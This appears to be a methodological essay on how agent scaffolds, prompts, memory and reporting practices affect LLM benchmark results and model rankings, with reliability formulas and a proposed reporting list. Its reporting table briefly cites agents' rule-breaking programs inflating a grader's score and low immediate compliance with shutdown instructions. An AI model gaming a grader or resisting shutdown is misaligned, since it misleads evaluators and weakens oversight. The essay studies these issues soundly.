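Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models. All the models then get the same instructions and tools, so a difference between two scores can't come from different software. It can still come from how well the scaffold suits each model. In the table above, model B would rank first if scaffold 1 were the standard and last if scaffold 2 were. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and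 up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A standard scaffold can also exclude some models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, moved its tests to new software in January 2026. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold (METR, 2026).

One reason to tune the scaffold for each model is that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a tool format it can't handle. To measure the best that current systems can do, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code. But it warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks hill-climbing, or adjusting a system until it does well on one particular test. If a team tries ten equally good scaffolds on the same tasks, and chance gives each score a standard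 deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

A second set of tasks removes this bias. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then measures the agent on a separate, larger test set with six runs per task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model. Using a separate test set doesn't solve the other problem with tuning, which is that two models now also differ in their scaffolds, and perhaps in how much work went into each one.

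Even with a tuned scaffold, a score is only a lower limit on what a model can do. If an agent solves a task without cheating, its model can solve that task with that scaffold's help. If the agent fails, the model might still have succeeded with another scaffold. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1, it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had, partly because small changes to the scaffold had brought substantial gains. Similarly, a forecasting study in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* treats forecasts based on an unoptimised agent as conservative, and bases its higher forecasts on the best publicly reported scores. But an agent's success may depend little on its model. In the original version of ComtradeBench, a script with no model scored almost as well as the best agents, so a high score there is weak evidence about any model.

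How much tuning helps in practice is unclear. In February, METR (2026) tested two company products, Claude Code and Codex, against its own general scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes half the time, and resampled the results many times to see how easily chance could reverse them. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, a scaffold in which separate model calls advise, propose and rate each action, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

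On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, Claude Code did seem to help the same model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This result and METR's may both be right, since the tasks and the standard scaffolds differed. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests have no user to respond. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. A scaffold tuned for daily work may therefore not be tuned for a test.

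METR's comparison also used ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5, and preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better with the scaffold it was given, so the comparison was not quite between tuned and untuned scaffolds.

### When an average hides opposite effects

The most direct way to isolate a scaffold's effect is to run one model in two scaffolds on the same tasks. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) did this with 80 private coding tasks and two runs per task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each ran in their own company's scaffold and in deepagents, a neutral scaffold. Opus solved 48.8% of the tasks in its company's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%, respectively.

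These averages don't show that the scaffolds were equally good. The 95% interval for the Opus difference runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, and the average combines two opposite results. On 61 tasks from the private code of Arjmandi's own company, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind. On 19 programming-contest problems, it was 23.7 points ahead. Together these give

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2 points.

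A contrast this large would be unlikely if the type of task made no difference (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose this division of the tasks after seeing the results, and the p-value does not account for other divisions that might have looked just as striking. Arjmandi therefore treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Before the main experiment, the two company systems tried all 256 tasks in the collection and disagreed on 24. Arjmandi kept all 24, so they made up 30% of the final set but only 9% of the collection. These tasks are useful for finding differences between systems, but an average over the final set doesn't describe the whole collection.

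With several models, an experiment can also measure how well particular models and scaffolds fit together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks and calculated an interaction residual for each pair:

Δ_mh = v_mh − v_m − v_h + v.

Here v_mh is the result for model m in scaffold h, v_m is the model's average over all scaffolds, v_h is the scaffold's average over all models, and v is the overall average. Suppose model A scores 90 and 70 in two scaffolds, and model B scores 60 and 80. Both scaffolds average 75, so comparing only these averages would suggest that the scaffold made no difference. Model A's residual in the first scaffold is 90 − 80 − 75 + 75 = 10. The model scores 10 points higher there than expected from the averages, and 10 points lower than expected in the other scaffold.

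Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to completion, meaning how often a run ended normally with something to grade, whether or not the answer was right. The residuals changed sign between benchmarks, so a model and scaffold that work well together on one kind of task may work badly together on another. Completion and success are worth recording separately, because a scorer that counts every timeout as a failure would miss runs that had already solved the task. In Arjmandi's experiment, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a working solution.

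The kinds of failure can also help separate the two contributions. Vats and Golev found that each of their three scaffolds had its own pattern of failures, which was similar for both models they tested, and they attribute these patterns to the scaffolds. Two models is a small sample, but a failure that recurs when the same scaffold is used with a different model is better evidence of the scaffold's effect than a failure seen with only one model.

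All these comparisons assume that nothing else changes. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, separates six factors, including the model, the harness, the tools and the provider (the service that runs the model). To measure the effect of a set of tools, its researchers hold the task, model, provider and harness fixed. Researchers often can't keep the same provider when they change the model, because many companies' models are available only through certain services. A measured difference between two such models may be partly due to their providers.

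### Splitting the variation into parts

In a crossed experiment, every model runs in every scaffold, and the results vary for several reasons at once. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how much each reason contributes using generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing. When examiners grade students' essays on different topics, a student's mark depends on the student, the topic and the examiner. Here the models are the students, the tasks are the topics and the scaffolds are the examiners.

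The method treats the outcome of each run as the sum of the effects of the model, the task and the scaffold, the interactions between them, and a residual for whatever remains. An example of an interaction is a model that does unusually well on certain tasks or in a certain scaffold. The size of each part is a variance, which measures how widely that part differs from one model, task or scaffold to the next.

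Whether a part counts as signal or noise depends on the claim. If a model does especially well in one scaffold, that is useful information for a company choosing a complete system. For someone ranking the models themselves, it is a source of error. The reliability of a ranking of models is

R = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a)),

where

- σ²_M is the variance between models in ability, averaged over tasks and scaffolds
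- σ²_IM is the variance of the model–task interaction
- σ²_MA is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction
- σ²_e is the residual variance
- n_i is the number of tasks
- n_a is the number of scaffolds

R is 1 if the ranking contains no error and 0 if it is entirely error. The formula doesn't include task difficulty or the general quality of the scaffolds, because they raise or lower every model's score equally.

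Each run either succeeds or fails, so Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. A model one unit above average succeeds 73% of the time on a task where the average model succeeds half the time. On this scale, the residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29.

Suppose the variance is 1 for models, 0.5 for the model–scaffold interaction and 1 for the model–task interaction. A laboratory can afford 150 trials per model. If it uses 150 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is

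1 / (1 + 1/150 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/150) ≈ 0.65.

If it uses 50 tasks and three scaffolds, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/3 + 3.29/150) ≈ 0.83.

The residual term is the same in both cases because the number of trials is the same. Using three scaffolds cuts the model–scaffold term from 0.5 to 0.17, while using fewer tasks adds only 0.013 to the model–task term.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability |
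|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.81 |

With one scaffold, reliability can't rise above 0.67, however many tasks are added. With only five tasks, adding scaffolds also eventually stops helping, because so few tasks don't even out the models' strengths and weaknesses. The table doesn't include the work of setting up each scaffold, which would make ten scaffolds much less attractive than three.

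A reliability of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of the ranking is correct. If the variations follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of models is in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(√R) / π.

This is 80% for a reliability (R) of 0.65 and 86% for 0.83. For R = 0 it is 50%, which is chance.

The same data can rank complete systems much more reliably. Suppose that scaffolds in general also have a variance of 0.5, and the task–scaffold interaction has a variance of 1. Differences between scaffolds now count as signal, so with 150 tasks the reliability is

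(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / (2 + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/150) ≈ 0.98.

Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two scaffolds put the same models in the same order on the same tasks:

ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n_i).

The model–task interaction is in the numerator because both scaffolds use the same tasks, so a model that happens to suit those tasks does well with both. With 150 tasks, the example gives 0.66.

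### Nine benchmarks from one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They count one model at two reasoning settings as two models. The last column of the table shows what the model reliability would be with unlimited tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark | Model–scaffold pairs tested | System reliability | Model reliability | With unlimited tasks |
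|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 56 of 102 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 37 of 51 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 25 of 38 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 42 of 69 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 26 of 48 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 14 of 26 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 34 of 42 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 30 of 36 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
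| Online-Mind2Web | 23 of 26 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

System reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994, and model reliability from 0.148 to 0.841. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, a model reliability of 0.148 would mean that about 63% of model pairs are ranked correctly. Inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

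The definitions almost guarantee that systems will have higher reliability than models alone, because they count the scaffold's effects as signal for systems but as noise for models. The size of the gap is more informative than its direction, and on some benchmarks the gap is very large.

Adding scaffolds could raise model reliability much more than adding tasks. Even unlimited tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10, the gain on τ-bench Airline. The published model reliabilities appear to describe rankings from a single scaffold, since they match the formula with n_a = 1. With unlimited tasks, the same formula gives τ-bench Airline a reliability of 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.86 with three. Online-Mind2Web would reach only 0.35 with three scaffolds and would need 17 to reach 0.75. These projections assume that the new scaffolds would vary in the same way as the old ones.

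Someone who wants to compare models on varied tasks can also combine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of one, would raise model reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that running the full set of benchmarks would cost more than $47,000, while running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

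The estimates for individual benchmarks are based on little data, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and many model-scaffold pairs are missing. On USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, there are 13 models and 14 pairs, so only one model can have run in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models can have done so. These two benchmarks therefore provide almost no direct evidence of whether changing the scaffold changes how the models rank, and their estimates depend heavily on the method's assumptions.

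The 95% intervals are correspondingly wide. On Online-Mind2Web, the interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so agreement between the two scaffolds could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. Even on CORE-Bench Hard, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947.

The scaffolds are also not a random sample. Most benchmarks have one general-purpose scaffold and one or more built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The τ-bench Airline set includes the few-shot agent whose examples overlapped with the test tasks, so some of the apparent model–scaffold interaction there could come from models making different use of the leaked examples.

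Reliability also depends on which models take part. If the models in the invented example were more alike, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, reliability with the same 150 tasks and single scaffold would drop from 0.65 to 0.32. Hardy and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to these leaderboards and the models on them.

Models' scores can be unreliable even when their ranking is reliable. A new scaffold that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves the ranking unchanged but could put them all below a safety threshold. When Hardy and colleagues included such shifts shared by all models, reliability fell on all nine benchmarks and was near zero for several.

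The leaderboard also has very few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so the residual mixes ordinary run-to-run variation with real differences between particular combinations. Hardy and colleagues say the data can't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another, because researchers chose which models to run in which scaffolds. To support such claims, researchers would have to plan the combinations in advance and run each one more than once.

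### A crossed experiment without a task

Szeider's task-free agents often wrote about their own nature, but no run removed their memory or self-feedback prompts. An experiment that ran every combination of model, memory setting and feedback prompt could test whether the model or these parts of the scaffold produced the pattern. It might use four models, memory on or off, and two wordings of the feedback prompt ("Plan your next step." and "Reflect on your experience."). With 30 runs of each of the 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, the experiment would have 480 runs.

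Every run should pass the agent's latest reply to the next cycle, whether memory is on or off. The memory setting then controls only whether the agent also receives its older notes and replies. If switching memory off also removed the reply to the feedback prompt, the prompt's wording could have no lasting effect.

All runs would last ten cycles with no time limit, and would use the same tools and the same limit on output length. The runs should be in random order, because if one model ran on Monday and another on Tuesday, a change at a provider could look like a difference between models. The software should also check which model version the provider is serving, as Arjmandi's did before each phase.

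The researchers would choose one main outcome before the first run, such as whether the agent's own nature is the main subject in at least five of the ten cycles. Each run then counts once, however much the agent writes. They could develop the coding rules on 32 pilot runs, two per combination, and leave those runs out of the analysis.

Two people would code each run without knowing which model and scaffold produced it. They would see the agent's text and actions, but not the model's name or the scaffold's prompts. The agent may still reveal the combination, for example by mentioning its notes, so the coders should also guess it. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed.

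A dated public registry should list the outcome, the number of runs, the comparisons and the rules for excluding broken runs. The first version of Arjmandi's paper described the study as preregistered, but the revised version explains that the plan was in the project's own code repository and that a document on an outside site described a different comparison. Two of the models also changed between the plan and the experiment, and the number of repeats fell from three to two, which raised the smallest average difference the study could expect to detect from 8–10 points to about 12.

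The table shows the effects that an experiment with 480 runs would have an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes independent runs, the usual 5% significance level and an outcome that occurs in about half of runs.

| Comparison | Runs | Smallest detectable difference | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on or off | 240 and 240 | 13 points | Older notes change how often these agents write about themselves |
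| "Plan" or "Reflect" | 240 and 240 | 13 points | The wording changes it |
| One model or another | 120 and 120 | 18 points | The models differ on average over the four versions of the scaffold |
| Effect of wording, with and without memory | Four groups of 120 | 26 points | Memory strengthens or weakens the effect of the wording |
| Effect of memory, in one model and another | Four groups of 60 | 36 points | The same memory store affects the two models differently |

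If one model wrote about itself in nearly all its runs under all four versions, and another hardly ever did, that would be good evidence that the pattern comes from the model, at least within this kind of scaffold. If all four models did so only when the prompt included an instruction to reflect and the scaffold fed their notes back to them, the scaffold would be the better explanation. The results could also be mixed, with one model writing about itself under any prompt and the others only when instructed to reflect. In that case, no single figure for the scaffold's effect would describe all four models.

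Detecting an interaction takes many more runs than detecting a simple difference. An experiment with three runs per combination, 48 in all, could detect an average effect of memory only if it was at least about 41 points, and would have almost no chance of showing whether that effect depends on the wording.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. First, the 30 runs in each combination could use three paraphrases of the prompt, ten runs each, to check that the result isn't peculiar to one wording. Kozachek and Srivastava saw large changes in some rates when they reworded a prompt. Second, because switching memory on also makes the prompt longer, a third memory condition could give the agent notes of similar length from an unrelated run. If these notes had the same effect as the agent's own, the agent's history couldn't be the cause. This condition would add 4 × 2 × 30 =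 240 runs.

The reliability formula roughly estimates the gain from the larger design. Without tasks, the model–task term disappears, and repeated runs reduce the residual. With the invented variances used earlier, three runs of each model in one scaffold would rank the models with a reliability of 0.39, and thirty runs in each of four versions would give 0.87. But these four versions share most of their code and differ in only two settings, so the 0.87 would apply to scaffolds that vary in those two ways. A completely different scaffold could still rank the models differently.

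## What should a study report about its scaffold?

A second team has to know what a published scaffold contained to change one part of it and keep the rest fixed. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. One report had used the official agent loop and the other a custom one. The version label on the official loop had also changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

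### How much papers disclose

They then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of these benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GAIA, test agents, and the other four are static sets of questions or short programming problems. One auditor read each paper and its public code repository and scored five fields as 1 (disclosed), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (absent). A paper's overall score is the average over the fields that apply to it.

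| Field | What full disclosure includes | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
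| Failures | Named categories, with counts and tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers fully specified the harness. Seven described the scaffold and tools to some extent, but none identified the exact environment image, the packaged operating system and software that the agent works in. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted papers to identify the image by its digest, a code calculated from the image's contents that changes whenever the contents do. A version tag is weaker evidence of which image was used because the maintainers can later attach the same tag to a different image.

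Leaving out the harness field lowers the agent average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores from 0.38 to 0.36, which doesn't support their suggestion that the field pulls the average down. The cost field explains more of the gap between the static and agent averages, but it was scored unevenly. MBPP, a static set of programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it reported this too. If every paper had scored zero for cost, the static average would be 0.53.

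The averages are therefore rough, but a few judgment calls probably don't explain the gap between them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could change two or three scores, and three half-point changes among the agent papers would move those papers' average by less than 0.04. However, twelve famous papers are not a representative sample of the literature, and the auditor scored two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench, only from the abstract and the repository. Later papers that report an agent's score on SWE-bench may also describe their scaffolds better than the paper that introduced the benchmark.

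*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a much larger collection of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It treats temperature and the output limit as the minimum needed to rerun a test, and for agents it adds the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on a run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these fields. Every agent result lacked both the evaluation plan and the run limits.

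This probably overstates how much the original researchers left out. The collection draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and user contributions, so it may lack settings that a paper gives in an appendix. Still, anyone who uses such collections to compare models won't see the missing settings. Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

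### What the proposed standards require

Moghadasi and Ghaderi turned their five fields into a manifest, a small file that the software can write after each run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a Harness Card with seven sections: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards fill in a wider set of fields from existing sources and flag any that are missing. The table compares the parts of each that matter most for repeating an agent experiment.

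| Detail | Manifest | Harness Card | Evaluation Cards, minimum fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | System prompt, or only a hash of it | No | No |
| Sampling settings | Yes | No | Temperature and output limit |
| Memory and truncation | No | Yes | No |
| Step or time limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retry rules | No | Yes | No |
| Human input | No | Points where a person must approve | No |
| Excluded runs | No | No | No |
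| Cost | Yes | No | No |

Two teams could follow the same completed Harness Card and get quite different results, because a card can omit instructions given to the agent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues filled one in for the most elaborate of three scaffolds they had tested. It lists a context limit of 32,000 tokens, retrieval of five old steps, and three attempts after a failure. It also records that the agent checks its own work, but not the instruction that tells it to. The wording of that instruction could affect the results, since Gringras found that a forceful review instruction lowered one model's accuracy by 22 points.

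A different weakness of the manifest is that it records the prompt as a hash. A second team can use the hash to confirm that it has the right prompt, but can't recover the prompt from it. The manifest also has no field for memory, which would be a serious gap in a task-free experiment.

Two other proposals have narrower aims. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* divides an agent's performance between the model, the scaffold and a "world reference", and groups what a study should report under identity, policy, budget and trace. It examines public claims that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, where tools such as a proof checker can account for much of the success. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents predict what their environments will do, proposes a minimal reproducible evaluation package.

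Of these, only Evaluation Cards is used on a large scale. There is still no good evidence that any of them makes results easier to reproduce. A direct test would have several teams repeat the same experiment, half with a completed card and half with only the paper, and compare how close each group came to the original result.

A completed checklist can also make a report look better than it is. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) uses STROBE, a checklist for observational studies in medicine, to report two studies of how agents behave at work. It marks all 22 items "Addressed", although the notes beside two of them describe changes still to be made. No item specifically requires a study to report its prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that their own scheme has a similar limit, since a badly designed experiment could get a perfect score by disclosing everything.

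### A reporting list

No proposal covers everything that changed results in the experiments described so far. The list below combines the proposals' useful parts and adds the items they lack.

| Item | What to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Full text of every instruction and template | Clearer shutdown instructions raised Gemini's immediate compliance from 7% to 100% |
| Model and provider | Exact version, reasoning setting, access service and run dates | MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between two interfaces to one model |
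| Sampling | Temperature, output limit, other settings and any seed | DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of problems in one setting and 20% at temperature zero |
| Tools | Descriptions and error messages as the model receives them | A soothing tool description lowered the strain that agents reported |
| Memory rules | What the scaffold saves, retrieves and deletes, and when | Without short-term memory, the phone agent M3A went from 13 successes to one |
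| Feedback text | Wording and timing of instructions to plan, reflect or review | A request to reflect can supply the subject that an agent then writes about |
| Truncation | Length limit, what goes first, and any summary prompt | A defect linked to trimmed context spoiled 314 of Starace's runs |
| Stopping and retries | All limits, retry rules, and whether the agent can stop | Two Claude instances that could stop usually did so before the "spiritual" stage |
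| Human replies | Every message, and the rule for answering | One of Szeider's patterns disappeared when he switched messaging off |
| Excluded runs | Number started, finished and excluded, with reasons | Leaving out lost runs doubled Opus's gain on GAIA from 14 to 28 points |
| Grader | Code or coding rules, version, and agreement between raters | Ten rule-breaking programs raised the best flight-delay score from 0.77 to 0.83 |
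| Costs | Tokens, tool calls, time and money, and what each count includes | Goose's token count may have left out much of the input |
| Full logs | Every input to the model and every output, in order | A bug in Claude Code kept deleting old reasoning, which its intended design would not reveal |

A paper can easily include its prompts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) prints the system prompt, the first task prompt and the feedback prompt for each task and mode in an appendix. It also explains the placeholders that the software fills in. One is the maximum number of actions, fixed at three for all the agentic tasks, so another team can see that the agent was told its limit.

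A study should report each tool's full description, not just its name, because descriptions often contain further instructions for the agent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the descriptions of five tools specify where the agent may write files, how to install software, and which tool it must not use for internet access.

When a study reports its memory rules, it should include anything that survives from one run to the next. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends wiping and rebuilding the file system or database before every trial. Otherwise a leftover file could act as unplanned memory. The paper also recommends checking what the agent actually did. If the task was to send an email, for example, the grader should check the mail server's log instead of asking a model whether the email was sent.

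If seeds can control more than one thing, a study should report how many it used for each. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of agents in Minecraft, records one seed for the game world and another for the agent. Its main comparison used five agent seeds but only one world, which a paper that mentioned only "five seeds" would hide. The results therefore show how much agents vary in that world, but not how much results vary across worlds.

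Excluding runs can greatly change a success rate. If a study reports 40 successes in 50 runs, or 80%, after excluding 30 others, the rate for all 80 runs could be anywhere from 50% (40/80), if every excluded run would have failed, to 87.5% (70/80), if every one would have succeeded. *RoboSeed* (2026), a proposed protocol for releasing robotics experiments, includes retries and exclusion rules so that readers can check the denominators.

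Studies should also report how many failures they excluded and why. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose training data for other models. Their software saved the scripts, scores and notes from each iteration under a commit hash, so it is possible to follow an agent's search step by step. They report fewer than ten crashes in over 500 iterations, but this count leaves out crashes they attributed to external incidents. A reader would also need the number of excluded crashes to judge how reliable the complete system was.

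Jiang and Colditz give a good example of how to report on a grader. One of their studies followed 200 agents and recorded "curiosity", which they defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need. They fixed the scoring rules in advance and had a separate language model rate all 3,600 tasks. Its ratings matched the rule-based scores on 98.9% of them. A person who hadn't seen those scores also checked 50 tasks at random and agreed with the scores every time, which is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 7%. Jiang and Colditz promise to release the logs on publication, and anyone who disagrees with their definition of curiosity could then apply another one to the same data.

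### Applying the list to a task-free experiment

Szeider's experiment in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) is a useful test of the list because its scaffold may have strongly influenced the agents. The table covers the paper's main text.

| Item | Given | Left for a second team to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | System prompt, apart from the tool instructions | The tool instructions |
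| Model and provider | Six dated versions, through the access service OpenRouter | Run dates, and which company's servers answered |
| Sampling | Temperature and output limit for each model | Whether every setting took effect |
| Tools | Five memory operations and a message tool | Descriptions and error messages |
| Memory and truncation | Labelled notes, plus the full message history | What happens if the history outgrows the context window |
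| Feedback text | Use of a reflect-and-plan template, and cosine similarity thresholds for the warnings | Wording of the template and warnings, and which embedding model turns the text into numbers for comparison |
| Stopping and retries | Ten cycles | Tool calls allowed per cycle, and what follows a failed call |
| Human replies | Minimal replies, only when asked, with a few examples | The rule for what to answer |
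| Excluded runs | 18 runs reported | Whether any others started |
| Grader | Descriptions of the three patterns | The rule for borderline runs |
| Costs | Average text lengths and tool use per model | Tokens and money |
| Full logs | Detailed summaries of three runs | The complete record of all 18 |

The missing template is the most serious gap because it shaped the text passed from each cycle to the next. The missing warnings probably matter less because Szeider reports that the software rarely triggered them in runs of ten cycles.

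The printed system prompt shows how much a summary can leave out. In his lecture, Szeider described the agents as having no task, goal or audience, but the prompt also describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", requires it to choose what to explore, and calls its final response in each cycle a private note to itself. These sentences could push an agent towards open-ended inquiry, and a team working only from the summary would probably omit them. The prompt also includes a warning not to mistake a website's content for the agent's instructions, although the agent had no internet access.

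Some of the reported settings may not be the ones the agents used. Szeider lists temperatures of 0.0 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for o3, but both are reasoning models, and Rabanser and colleagues found that users could not change the temperature of the reasoning models they tested. If OpenRouter or OpenAI ignored the values, the agents ran at temperatures other than those listed. A study can catch this problem by recording both the settings its scaffold requests and the ones the provider accepts.

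Szeider's lecture slides link to a public code repository for the scaffold. Released code can show a second team the templates, retries and error messages, as long as the team can identify the version used for the original 18 runs. The slides call the agent's memory a scratchpad, while the paper describes labelled notes with search and delete functions. This may only be a change of name, but a commit identifier would let readers check which memory design the runs used.

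Releasing the code wouldn't provide the operator's replies, because a person wrote them. The paper's averages suggest that the agents sent about 79 messages across all 18 runs, so printing every exchange would be practical. A written rule for answering the agents would also help, because another operator might say much more or much less.

If five missing details each had three reasonable versions, a second team repeating Szeider's experiment would have to guess among 3⁵ = 243 possible set-ups. If it found fewer philosophical agents, it couldn't tell whether Szeider's result was unusual or its own guesses had changed the experiment.

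### Cost, secrecy, leaks and withdrawn models

Reporting all this takes work, but software can do most of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source scaffolds save a manifest at the end of every run. Text logs are small. Szeider's agents produced about 1.1 million characters of responses across all 18 runs, which is roughly a megabyte. Removing private information from logs can take much longer, especially if the agents worked with real emails or customer records. In that case, researchers could publish a sample they have checked and give reviewers access to the rest.

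Running a second scaffold costs more than describing the first, but it can be affordable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, twice each, for $215.79, or about 12 cents per run. Changing from the simplest scaffold to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same scaffold differed by only 2.5 to 5. These results show how much an undisclosed scaffold could contribute to a difference between similar models. They don't establish that scaffolds usually matter more than models, because the study used models with nearly equal scores and deliberately different scaffolds.

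Companies that consider their prompts and context management trade secrets could still publish the tools, limits, memory rules and costs. They could also publish a fingerprint of the secret files, like the SHA-256 codes that *MC-EvoBench* provides for its own files. An auditor who later saw a company's prompt could confirm that it was the one used in the test. It would probably be most useful to report a second score from a public scaffold, which other teams could try to reproduce.

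Publishing tasks and logs may spoil a benchmark, because later models can learn the answers in training or agents can find them online. Researchers can release complete logs for practice tasks, keep the test tasks private and publish each test task's result under a code number. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) used only the training and development tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, so it revealed nothing from the hidden test set. A task-free experiment has no answers to leak. Future models might still imitate published transcripts of agents left alone, but they might also imitate the quotations that papers already print.

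Even a fully documented experiment can't be rerun once its model is withdrawn, but logs preserve some of the evidence. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* took 147 archived runs by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and studied all 71 that had failed. Its software reran the agent's recorded code in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without calling the model, and compared each output with the original. This can show whether the recorded actions still have the same effects. The researchers couldn't tell from the archive how the original software had handled random numbers, so they also tested a fixed rule that reset the random number generator before every interaction. A study may therefore need to log the state of the environment as well as the agent's actions.

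Replay also can't show what GPT-4o would have done with a different memory store or prompt, because that would require new replies from the model. If a study includes a model with downloadable weights, later teams could test such changes on their own copy.
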